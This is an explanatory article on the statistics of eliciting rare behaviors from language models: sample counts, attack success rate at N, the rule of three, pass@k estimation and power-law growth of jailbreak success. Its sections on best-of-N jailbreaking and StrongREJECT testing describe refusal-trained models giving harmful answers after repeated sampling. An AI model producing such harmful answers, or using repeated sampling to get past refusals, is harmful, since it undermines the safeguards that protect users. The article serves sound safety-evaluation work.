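# How many samples it takes to elicit rare behaviors from language models

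## What is being counted when a language model is sampled for a rare behavior?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece. Developers train the models behind chatbots and software agents to decline dangerous requests and avoid harmful actions, and a well-trained model does so almost every time. But each output is partly random, so a prompt that the model has refused a hundred times may produce something else on the next run. An output with a probability of one in a million will turn up regularly in a system that answers billions of requests. People who test for such outputs have to decide how many samples to draw and which prompts to use, then work out what the number of failures, often zero, implies about the outputs they haven't drawn.

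### How a model produces an output

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given a text, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. A program called the decoder picks one token and appends it to the text. The model then scores the vocabulary again for the longer text, and this repeats until the output is complete.

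The decoder can take the most probable token each time, which is called greedy decoding. More often it draws at random according to the tokens' probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 comes up in about a fifth of draws. This is the main reason the same prompt gives different outputs. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary between runs, uses a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The tokens' scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and changing only the temperature changes their probabilities as follows.

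| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

Suppose a tester wants to know how often this agent denies a request outright. In 1,000 runs of the same model with the same scores, she should expect about one denial at temperature 0.5, about 19 at temperature 1 and about 79 at temperature 2. A higher temperature moves probability from the likely tokens to the unlikely ones, so the agent denies requests more often and looks up the order less often.

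At temperature 1, the decoder samples from the model's learned distribution unmodified, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding (*Reliability Under Randomness*, 2026). Two other common methods restrict which tokens can be sampled. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. Both give every other token a probability of zero. If a behavior can only begin with one of the discarded tokens, no number of samples will produce it under those settings, although it may appear readily under others.

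Testers cannot always choose these settings. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists all three as unsupported and ignored for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message from a model that accepts only the default temperature of 1. A test of such a model measures its behavior as the provider serves it, which is also how users encounter it.

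Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining differences mostly to server load. Servers process requests in batches whose size varies with load, and batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round at each addition, a different order can produce slightly different scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is selected.

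One changed token can greatly alter the rest of the output, because every later token depends on it. In an agent, it may lead to a different database query or a refusal instead of a refund, and the result of that action then becomes part of the text the agent continues from.

The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it (*States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them*, 2025). Any one long text is therefore improbable. If each of 200 tokens has probability 0.9, the whole text has a probability below one in a billion. But many different texts can show the same behavior. A model can deny a refund in countless wordings, for example. Because the probability of a behavior is the sum over all the outputs that show it, it can be substantial even when each output is very improbable, and testers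 usually estimate it by sampling outputs and counting how many show the behavior.

### What counts as an occurrence

The target behavior is the output or action the tester is looking for. To be counted, it must be defined so that each output either shows it or doesn't. A judge applies this definition to each output, recording 1 if it shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The judge can be a person, a classifier (a program trained to sort texts into categories) or another language model.

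A judge's verdict can be wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from an "oracle", which applies the tester's own criteria perfectly. Testers want to know how often the oracle would return 1, but they observe only how often the judge does. The definition itself can also be wrong. In the paper's example, a rule that treats any response containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe is precise but has nothing to do with safety.

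Some judges give a grade, so the tester has to choose a cut-off. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a judge for harmful answers that has five grades from 0 to 1, and they count an output as harmful if it scores 0.75 or higher. A cut-off of 0.5 would define a broader target behavior, with a probability at least as high on every prompt.

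With the behavior and the judge fixed, each prompt has an elicitation probability p, the chance that one output sampled from that prompt shows the target behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, formally define p as the expected value of the 0-or-1 verdict over the model's outputs for the prompt. Angell and colleagues call the same quantity "query-risk". A single output gives only a yes or a no, while p can take any value from 0 to 1, so a tester would expect one refusal if p = 0 but could easily see one if p = 0.4. The value of p depends on the model, prompt, decoding settings and judge, and changing any of them can change it.

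### Three ways to spend ten thousand samples

Angell and colleagues point out that safety tests can vary along two axes, the inputs a model receives and the outputs it produces for one input. Much confusion about rare behaviors comes from mixing up the two. A tester who can sample 10,000 outputs could draw them all from one prompt, draw 100 from each of 100 prompts, or collect 10,000 different prompts and draw one from each. Suppose the judge flags ten outputs in each case.

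If all 10,000 samples came from one prompt, the ten flagged outputs give an estimate of that prompt's p, 10/10,000 = 0.001, but no information about any other prompt. She can use p to calculate the chance that N further samples from the same prompt will contain at least one occurrence, which is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

When a model is sampled repeatedly on each of many prompts, the usual quantity of interest is the attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, which is the average share of prompts for which at least one of N attempts shows the target behavior. The name comes from research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes it as the expected value of an average over prompts, where a prompt contributes 1 if any of its N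 attempts is judged to show the behavior, and further successes on that prompt add nothing. If 100 attempts on each of 100 prompts produce ten flagged outputs, the measured ASR@100 is 10% when the ten come from different prompts and 1% when they all come from the same prompt. The share of individual attempts that succeeded, which estimates ASR@1, is 0.1% in both cases.

How ASR@N grows depends on how p varies across the prompts. The following example uses four invented prompts and shows the chance that each yields the behavior within N attempts.

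| Elicitation probability p | N = 1 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.5% | nearly 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the set (ASR@N) | 13.8% | 52.2% | 75.0% |

The failure share, 1 − ASR@N, falls from 86.2% to 47.8% and then to 25%, where it stays because the last of the four prompts never elicits the behavior. If all four prompts had the same p, equal to the average of about 0.138, each would almost certainly elicit the behavior within 100 attempts. A prompt set's ASR@1 therefore doesn't determine its ASR@100.

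This makes it easy to compare rates that measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two jailbreak methods in which one method got 392 outputs per prompt and the other got one. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per output has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 outputs, so the method with more outputs would have looked far better even if the two had been equally effective per output. They also object to the term "attack success rate" because it sounds like the fraction of attacks that succeed, but it usually measures the fraction of goals that at least one attack achieved.

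The attempts also need a description. Feng and colleagues treat each attempt as an independent draw of the prompt's wording, the response and the verdict together. Where the wording changes between attempts, p is an average over wordings as well as outputs. Independence is a natural assumption when a program resamples a fixed prompt, but a poor one when an attacker reads each response and adapts the next attempt to it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, argues that single-attempt, multi-attempt and multi-turn success rates (multi-turn attacks spread a request over a conversation) measure different things and should not be joined into one robustness curve unless the attacks, judges and sampling rules match.

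The remaining design, 10,000 different queries with one answer each, resembles the ordinary use of a released model. The quantities of interest are the expected number of occurrences among n queries, which is n times the average p, and the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one of the n answers shows the behavior. Ten flagged answers in 10,000 put the average p at about 0.001, so a million similar queries should produce about 1,000 occurrences. Every query might have p = 0.001, or ten of the 10,000 might have p close to 1 and the rest p = 0. In the second case, the worst-query risk, which is the largest p in the set, is about a thousand times higher. One answer per query cannot distinguish these cases, but resampling the ten flagged queries quickly would, because the behavior would almost never recur in the first case and would recur nearly every time in the second.

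### Test size and deployment size

Jones and colleagues estimate that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. If each of m test queries and n deployment queries gets one answer, and each answer has probability p = 10^−6 of showing the behavior, the expected number of occurrences is m/10^6 in testing and n/10^6 in deployment.

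| Number of answers | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% |

A test with m = 1,000 will miss the behavior 99.9% of the time, and a deployment with n = one billion will produce it about 1,000 times, even if the model and the distribution of queries stay the same. Jones and colleagues list distribution shift, a change in the kind of queries, as a separate reason why tests miss failures.

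In the row for a million answers, the expected number of occurrences is 1, but the chance of at least one is about 63%. If a model gives a million answers a day, about 37% of days will have no occurrence, another 37% will have exactly one, and the rest will have two or more. Angell and colleagues give the same case in a footnote, with a million queries a day at 10^−6 each, and treat the chance of at least one harmful output as roughly equal to the expected number. That approximation works only when the expected number is far below 1.

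An average of 10^−6 can also come from a very uneven distribution. Suppose 100 of a million queries have p = 0.01 and the rest have p = 0. The expected number of occurrences is again 1. A random test set of 1,000 of these queries has a 90% chance of containing none of the 100, in which case the tester will never see the behavior, no matter how many times she resamples each query.

Finding no instances of a behavior in 1,000 queries is weak evidence about what will happen in a billion. This result is expected if every query has probability p = 10^−6 of producing the behavior, but it would also occur 37% of the time if every query had p = 0.001. In that case, a billion queries would produce the behavior about a million times.

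## How many samples does a single prompt need?

Suppose a tester samples one prompt over and over, and each output shows the target behavior with the same probability p, whatever the earlier outputs were. One output misses with probability 1 − p. Two independent outputs both miss with probability (1 − p)^2, and N of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one hit, meaning at least one output that shows the behavior, is what remains:

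P(at least one hit in N samples) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the same formula for a model that makes repeated attempts at one math problem or one jailbreak prompt. To find how many samples give a chance c of at least one hit, set the formula equal to c, so that (1 − p)^N = 1 − c, and take logarithms of both sides:

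N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

The table gives N, rounded up to a whole sample.

| Elicitation probability p | 50% chance of a hit | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 10^−3 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10^−4 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10^−5 | 69,315 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10^−6 | 693,147 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the three columns are roughly 0.7/p, 3/p and 4.6/p. A behavior that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many samples. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more samples.

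For a one-in-10,000 behavior, 10,000 samples give only a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. The chance is the same for a one-in-a-million behavior in a million samples. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) notes that drawing from a model until a behavior appears takes 1/p draws on average, where p is the behavior's probability on each draw. For a one-in-10,000 behavior, the average is 10,000 draws, but the number varies widely. Half of all testers would see their first hit within 6,932 draws, and one in twenty would still not have seen one after 29,956. Earlier misses don't shorten the remaining wait, so if p really is 10^−4, a tester who has already drawn 10,000 misses should expect to need another 10,000 draws.

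In practice the tester doesn't know p, and it can differ a lot between ordinary-looking prompts. Xun and colleagues measured how often Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, used a particular swear word. The probability was 1.77 × 10^−5 when the prompt asked whether empathy for video game characters is healthy, and 2.40 × 10^−4 when it asked for a scene involving Godzilla and the characters of a video game. For a 95% chance of seeing the word at least once, a tester would need about 169,000 samples from the first prompt or 12,500 from the second.

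### Finding a hit and measuring p

If the judge was right, one hit proves that the behavior can occur, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often. If one of 10,000 samples is a hit, the natural estimate is p = 10^−4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 × 10^−6 to 5.6 × 10^−4, a factor of more than 200. With ten hits in 10,000, the interval is proportionally narrower, from 4.8 × 10^−4 to 1.8 × 10^−3. Angell and colleagues give this second interval in a footnote, but they print the upper end as 1.8 × 10^−4, which must be a misprint because it is below the lower end.

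The number of hits in N samples has mean Np and standard deviation √(Np(1 − p)), so the relative standard error of the estimate of p is about 1/√(Np) when p is small. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 hits, or about 100/p samples. For p = 10^−4, that is a million samples, about 33 times as many as the tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. Halving the error to 5% takes four times as many samples.

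Xun and colleagues drew 50 million responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B for each of 20 prompts, with at most 50 tokens per response, to build reference data for their benchmark, which compares methods of generating examples of rare behaviors. They chose 50 million so that a behavior with p = 10^−5 would produce about 500 hits, which keeps the relative standard error below 5%. They then used simple text-matching rules to label every response for seven behaviors, such as swearing or using a Chinese character, so they could use the same samples to measure all seven. Even with this many samples, only 108 of the 140 combinations of prompt and behavior reached 500 hits.

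A small model with short answers and an automatic rule makes this affordable. With a large model and a judge that is itself a language model, testers will more often have a few thousand samples and no hits at all. That result still puts a limit on p. If p were large, N misses in a row would be unlikely, and the value of p at which they have only a 5% chance satisfies (1 − p)^N = 0.05. For large N, this gives

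p ≈ 3/N

If a tester samples a prompt n times and never sees the behavior, she can say with 95% confidence that the probability of seeing it in a single sample is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 samples without the behavior, the bound is 3 × 10^−4. Lowering the bound to 10^−6 takes about three million samples without the behavior.

The bound is weaker than it may sound. The 95% means that if p were above 3/N, fewer than 5% of such tests would produce no hits. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 3/N, which would also depend on the tester's prior beliefs about p. After 10,000 samples with no hits, p could still be 3/10,000, in which case another 10,000 samples would have a 95% chance of producing at least one hit.

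A tester who samples until the first hit, on draw N, and reports 1/N as the estimate of p will overestimate p on average, because an early lucky hit produces a very large estimate. The average of 1/N is p ln(1/p)/(1 − p), which for p = 10^−4 is about nine times the true value. Fixing the number of samples in advance avoids this bias.

### Estimating success at k attempts from a larger set of draws

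Testers often want to know the chance of at least one success in k attempts, say 100, rather than p itself. A tester could make 100 attempts and record whether any succeeded, but this yields only a single yes or no. If she has made more than 100 attempts, she can estimate the chance more precisely.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard method. They were testing Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, so the behavior they looked for was a program that passes its tests. They drew 200 programs per problem and estimated success for up to 100 attempts. With N draws, of which h are hits, their estimate of success at k attempts is

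1 − C(N − h, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k draws that contain no hit. The estimate is therefore the success rate the tester would get by trying every group of k that her N draws allow. Each such group, taken by itself, contains no hit with probability (1 − p)^k, so the fraction also averages (1 − p)^k over repeated experiments, and the estimate is unbiased.

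A more obvious approach is to substitute h/N for p in the formula, giving 1 − (1 − h/N)^k. With one hit in 200 draws and k = 100, this gives 39%. The estimator of Chen and colleagues gives 50%, because half of all groups of 100 draws contain the one hit. The obvious approach gives estimates that are too low on average because the curve (1 − p)^k bends upward, so underestimating p raises the predicted chance of failure by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Chen and colleagues found that some of this underestimation remained even with more than five times as many draws as attempts.

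For large N, the binomial coefficients become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. A program can instead compute the fraction as the product of (1 − k/i) for i from N − h + 1 to N, which has one factor per hit.

A single estimate can be far off even when the estimator is unbiased. With no hits in 200 draws, the estimator returns zero for every k up to 200. By the rule of three, p could still be as high as 1.5%, which would make the chance of success in 100 attempts 78%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on evaluating coding agents, therefore lists as a requirement of the method that the number of draws be large relative to k. The only other requirement it lists is that the draws be independent.

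The estimator also works only up to k = N, where it returns 1 if there was any hit and 0 otherwise. With 200 draws, there are no groups of 201 to examine. No unbiased estimator exists for larger k, because the expected value of any estimate computed from the hit count is a polynomial in p of degree at most N. The true chance of success in k attempts is a polynomial of degree k, so the two cannot agree for every p. Estimating the chance of success in 10,000 attempts from 200 draws therefore requires an added assumption, such as p being close to h/N.

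### How sampling cost relates to KL divergence

The number of samples a behavior takes is also a measure of how far the model would have to move to show it every time. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions Q and P over outputs y, it is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ_y Q(y) ln(Q(y)/P(y))

which is the average, over outputs drawn from Q, of the logarithm of how much more probable they are under Q than under P. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

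Let P be the model's distribution over outputs for one prompt. Let P_S be the same distribution conditioned on the behavior, which is what the tester gets by sampling from the model and keeping only the hits. All the hits together have probability p under P and probability 1 under P_S. Conditioning leaves their relative odds alone, so it multiplies the probability of each hit by 1/p. The ratio inside the logarithm is then 1/p for every output that P_S can produce, and the average is simply

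KL(P_S‖P) = ln(1/p)

The expected number of samples to the first hit is 1/p, which equals e^KL. For p = 10^−4, the conditioned model is ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2 nats from the original, and the first hit takes an average of e^9.2 ≈ 10,000 samples. Every tenfold drop in p adds 2.3 nats, so a one-in-a-million behavior puts the conditioned model 13.8 nats away. Both the divergence and the expected number of samples depend only on p, so they are the same whether the hits are variants of one sentence or thousands of unrelated texts.

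Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) derive this identity in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* for the opposite purpose of forcing a model's outputs to satisfy a requirement. They also show that the conditioned distribution is the closest to the original, in this measure, of all distributions that always satisfy the requirement. In their example, a model gives a sentence saying potatoes were first cultivated in South America 100 times the probability of the same sentence about Africa. If both sentences meet the requirement, conditioning preserves that ratio, but other ways of enforcing the requirement might not.

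This also gives testers an upper bound on the expected wait for a hit. Suppose someone has altered a model so that it always shows the behavior on a given prompt, and the altered model lies 12 nats from the original. The conditioned model is then at most 12 nats from the original, so ln(1/p) is at most 12. The original model's p is therefore at least 6 × 10^−6, and the expected wait is at most about 163,000 samples. It could be far shorter, since the alteration may also have changed much that is unrelated to the behavior. Top-p sampling would bias estimates of the distance, so *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) computes KL divergences only from samples that use the model's full distribution at every token.

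### When the formula fails

The analysis so far makes three assumptions, each of which can be false: p is the same for every draw, the draws are independent, and the behavior is possible under the test's settings.

With greedy decoding, p for one prompt is practically 0 or 1, so a tester learns no more from a thousand samples than from one. Sampling at a low temperature is close to greedy decoding. For Hydari and Iqbal's toy customer-support agent, 155 samples at temperature 1 give a 95% chance of seeing it deny a request. With the same token scores, it would take about 3,800 samples at temperature 0.5 and 3.6 million at temperature 0.25.

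Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 with one attempt per problem and 0.8 with 100, which they attribute to the greater variety of outputs at higher temperatures. On a single problem with independent draws, the best temperature would be the same for any number of attempts, because the setting with the highest chance of success per attempt, p, also gives the highest chance of at least one success. The shift must therefore come from averaging over problems, presumably because a higher temperature raises p on problems the model rarely solves and lowers it on those it usually solves.

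Correlated draws provide less information than the same number of independent draws. If a service stores its answers and returns each one 100 times, 10,000 draws contain only 100 separate outputs, and the chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 behavior falls from 63% to 1%. A hidden condition that all the draws share can have a similar effect. Suppose a provider runs two versions of a model and assigns each test session to one of them at random. One version has p = 2 × 10^−4 and the other never shows the behavior. The average p is 10^−4, so the formula gives a 95% chance of seeing the behavior in 30,000 samples. The real chance is just under 50%, because half of all sessions use the version that never shows it.

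A related mistake is to treat several checks on one output as several samples. *Beyond Pass@k* criticizes coding-agent evaluations that give the estimator the number of test cases for a single program instead of the number of programs, so that a program that passes 19 of 20 tests counts as 20 samples rather than one.

Schaeffer and colleagues examined 128 math problems and 159 jailbreak prompts individually and report that each follows the curve the formula predicts. This is weaker evidence for independence than it appears, because the standard procedure they describe computes each prompt's curve from its total number of hits, which gives nearly the predicted shape even if all the hits came in one burst. A better check is to keep the draws in order, divide them into blocks of N, and compare the share of blocks containing a hit with 1 − (1 − p)^N.

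Truncation, as in top-k and top-p sampling, can make p exactly zero, which makes both N and ln(1/p) infinite. Kim and colleagues point out that fine-tuning alone never removes an output completely, because the softmax leaves every token some probability. Sampling alone can't show that p is zero, because N misses in a row only put p below about 3/N.

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) explains that models put a little probability on words that may not belong in the context because training heavily penalizes them for giving almost no probability to a word that then appears. Truncation is a way to undo this. Some rare outputs in an untruncated test may come from this extra probability and would never appear in a product that truncates. But truncation can also make a behavior more frequent, because it redistributes the probability of the removed tokens among the remaining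 ones. Xun and colleagues sampled without truncation, and Chen and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95, so the two setups would measure different values of p even for the same model and prompt.

### Ten thousand samples for each of 313 requests

Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a refusal benchmark, to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. They used the requests as written, with no jailbreak. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1, for a total of more than 15 million sampled answers. A fine-tuned language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

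| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With greedy decoding, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to one of 313 requests. With 10,000 samples, it did so for about 56. Llama-3.1-8B went from five to about 232.

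The two columns differ in decoding as well as in the number of samples, so the increase can't all be attributed to repetition. A single sample at temperature 1 might already succeed on more requests than the greedy answer does, and it would be a cleaner baseline because it is the N = 1 point of the same curve. The judge also had 10,000 chances per request to flag a harmless answer by mistake. The increase itself is hard to doubt, but the exact percentages depend on how often the judge made this mistake.

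The right-hand column also does not give the share of requests with p above zero, since a request with p = 10^−5 has only a 9.5% chance of producing a hit in 10,000 samples. For each of the 82% of requests on which Olmo-3-7B produced nothing harmful, the rule of three puts p below about 3 × 10^−4. A larger test would probably find more hits among them. With so many requests, some may even lie above the bound, since if all 313 had p = 3 × 10^−4, about 16 would still produce no hits in 10,000 samples. The compute needed to go much further by brute force led Angell and colleagues to use importance sampling, which estimates small probabilities from fewer samples.

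The models' ranking also depended on the number of samples. Angell and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B (their text says "Llama-3.2-8B" here, apparently by mistake) gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request. The single-prompt formula shows how this can happen. A request with p = 10^−3 has a 1% chance of a hit in ten samples and a 63% chance in 1,000. A model with many such requests will look safer in a small test than a model with a few requests at p = 0.1, but less safe in a large one.

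## Why does success over many prompts grow as a power law?

For a single prompt, the chance of at least one hit rises quickly once N passes 1/p and then flattens near 100%. The average of this chance over a set of prompts usually rises much more gradually, and often follows a power law over thousands of attempts. This is because of how p varies across the set, especially how many prompts have a p close to zero.

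### The observation

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled language models up to 10,000 times per problem on math and programming tasks, looking for a correct solution. The paper measures "coverage", the share of problems with at least one correct solution among N samples, which is ASR@N with problems in place of prompts. On 128 problems from MATH, a set of math word problems, the coverage of the very small model Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. On programming-contest problems, Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1%, while every Pythia model still had zero coverage after 10,000 samples.

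To describe the curves, they borrowed a formula from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which had related the logarithm of a model's success rate to its training compute. With a and b positive, it is

−ln(ASR@N) ≈ aN^(−b)

A plot of −ln(ASR@N) against N on logarithmic axes is then a straight line with slope −b. Brown and colleagues found that this held approximately for most tasks and models. The clearest exception was Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of formal math proofs.

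In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and reported the same kind of "power-law-like behavior".

### The puzzle

For one prompt, the chance of no hit in N attempts is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. A power law falls far more slowly. With b = 0.3, a typical value for these curves, multiplying the number of attempts by ten only halves −ln(ASR@N), whatever the starting number. Schaeffer and colleagues asked how an average of exponentials could behave this way.

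The proposed explanation is that prompts need very different numbers of attempts before they are likely to succeed. Let p be a prompt's chance of success on each attempt. After N attempts, nearly all the prompts with p well above 1/N have succeeded at least once, and hardly any of those with p well below 1/N have. The remaining failures therefore come mostly from prompts with p below about 1/N. Raising N tenfold removes roughly those with p between 1/(10N) and 1/N.

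If each tenfold range of p holds half as many prompts as the range above it, the number of prompts still without a hit halves each time N rises tenfold. A quantity that falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in N follows a power law, here with b = log10(2) ≈ 0.3.

### The two theorems

Let f(p) be the density of p over the prompts, so that the area under f between two values is the share of prompts in that range. The failure share is the average of the single-prompt failure chances:

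1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law in N requires a power law in f near zero, and that the second is also enough for the first. If f(p) is close to Cp^(b−1) for small p, with C and b positive, then for large N

−ln(ASR@N) ≈ CΓ(b)N^(−b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, Γ(b) = ∫₀^∞ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du, which is a constant for each b. Conversely, if −ln(ASR@N) approaches AN^(−b) for large N and f behaves regularly near zero, then f(p) approaches (A/Γ(b))p^(b−1) as p goes to zero.

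The proof of the first theorem is short. Pick a small cut-off ε. Prompts with p above ε contribute at most (1 − ε)^N to the failure share, which soon becomes negligible. Below the cut-off, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN) wherever it matters, and f(p) is close to Cp^(b−1), so the failure share is approximately

∫ Cp^(b−1) e^(−pN) dp

Now substitute z = pN. The factor p^(b−1) becomes z^(b−1)N^(−(b−1)), and dp becomes dz/N, so all the powers of N combine into N^(−b):

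CN^(−b) ∫ z^(b−1) e^(−z) dz = CΓ(b)N^(−b)

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on getting more correct answers from a fixed sampling budget, gives this derivation for the failure share itself. Schaeffer and colleagues add a last step to show that −ln(ASR@N) has the same limit, because −ln(1 − x) is approximately x when the failure share x is small.

The converse uses the same substitution. The failure share is approximately (1/N) ∫ e^(−z) f(z/N) dz, which can shrink as N^(−b) at every large N only if f(z/N) scales as (z/N)^(b−1). Schaeffer and colleagues assume here that f is continuous and does not oscillate wildly near zero, and that no share of prompts has p exactly equal to 0. Even if f does oscillate, Karamata's Tauberian theorem shows that the share of prompts with p below x must approach Ax^b/Γ(b + 1) as x goes to zero.

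As N grows, only the density of p near zero matters. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the failure share is exactly 1/(N + 1), so b = 1. Any other continuous density with a finite, positive value at zero also gives b = 1. If p is uniform between 0.1 and 1, no prompts have p near zero, and the failure share falls exponentially.

### A worked example

Suppose that p follows a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution, whose density is 0.5p^(−1/2). Half of the prompts have p above 0.25, and the mean of p is 1/3. The theorem applies with C = 0.5 and b = 0.5. Since Γ(0.5) ≈ 1.772, the failure share should approach 0.886/√N. The table compares this approximation with the exact failure share and with the failure share for a set in which every prompt has p = 1/3.

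| N | Failure share, Beta(0.5, 1) | 0.886/√N | Failure share, every p = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 88.6% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 27.0% | 28.0% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 8.83% | 8.86% | below 10^−15 % |
| 1,000 | 2.80% | 2.80% | practically 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.89% | 0.89% | practically 0% |

The two sets have the same ASR@1, but after 100 attempts, about one prompt in eleven in the Beta set still has no hit, while every prompt in the other set has at least one.

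A small minority of prompts causes the difference. In the Beta set, a fraction 1/√N of the prompts have p below 1/N, and these prompts account for about 84% of the failure share at N. At N = 10,000, they are the 1% of prompts with p below 10^−4.

Removing the hardest prompts would remove the power law. About 3% of the prompts in the Beta set have p below 0.001. Without them, the failure share at N = 10,000 would be below 0.005% instead of 0.89%. The exponent therefore depends on the choice of prompts as well as on the model.

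### What happens at low success rates

Both observed power laws describe −ln(ASR@N), while the argument above is about the failure share. The two are nearly equal only when ASR@N is close to 1. At a failure share of 10%, −ln(ASR@N) is 0.105, but at 50% it is 0.69 and at 99% it is 4.6. For Gemma-2B on programming problems, −ln(ASR@N) fell from 8.5 to 2.6 over the 10,000 samples, while the failure share fell only from 99.98% to 92.9%. A straight line on a logarithmic plot of −ln(ASR@N) might describe this range usefully, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

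When N is far below 1/p for every prompt, ASR@N is approximately N times the average p. The easiest prompts dominate that average, so we can learn little about the density near zero from a curve in this range. Dividing every p in the Beta example by 100 lowers the largest to 0.01, but the density near zero is still proportional to p^(−1/2), so the theorem still gives b = 0.5.

| N | ASR@N | Failure share | −ln(ASR@N) | Slope of −ln(ASR@N) since the previous row |
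|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 99.7% | 5.70 | |
| 10 | 3.2% | 96.8% | 3.43 | −0.22 |
| 100 | 25.4% | 74.6% | 1.37 | −0.40 |
| 1,000 | 72.0% | 28.0% | 0.329 | −0.62 |
| 10,000 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0.093 | −0.55 |
| 100,000 | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0.028 | −0.51 |

The slope steepens past −0.5 before settling back toward it. A straight line fitted to the first five points has a slope of −0.46 and explains 97% of the variance, so a tester who saw only those points could easily mistake the whole curve for a power law.

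Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, make the related point that the failure share itself can be a sum of two power laws, with the faster-falling one much larger at first. If the failure share after N attempts is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.2, for example, it falls by a factor of 3.1 between 10 and 100 attempts, but by only 1.6 between 1,000 and 10,000. The slower-falling term sets the exponent as N grows large, but a small experiment would mostly measure the faster one.

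### The two datasets again

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the formula to Brown and colleagues' results for seven Pythia models on the 128 MATH problems, and to Hughes and colleagues' results for text versions of the 159 HarmBench requests. The table gives some of their fitted values. The last two columns are calculated from a and b.

| Model and task | a | b | ASR@10,000 according to the fit | Increase in N that halves −ln(ASR@N) |
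|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, math | 8.026 | 0.194 | 26% | 36-fold |
| Pythia 160M, math | 6.591 | 0.280 | 61% | 12-fold |
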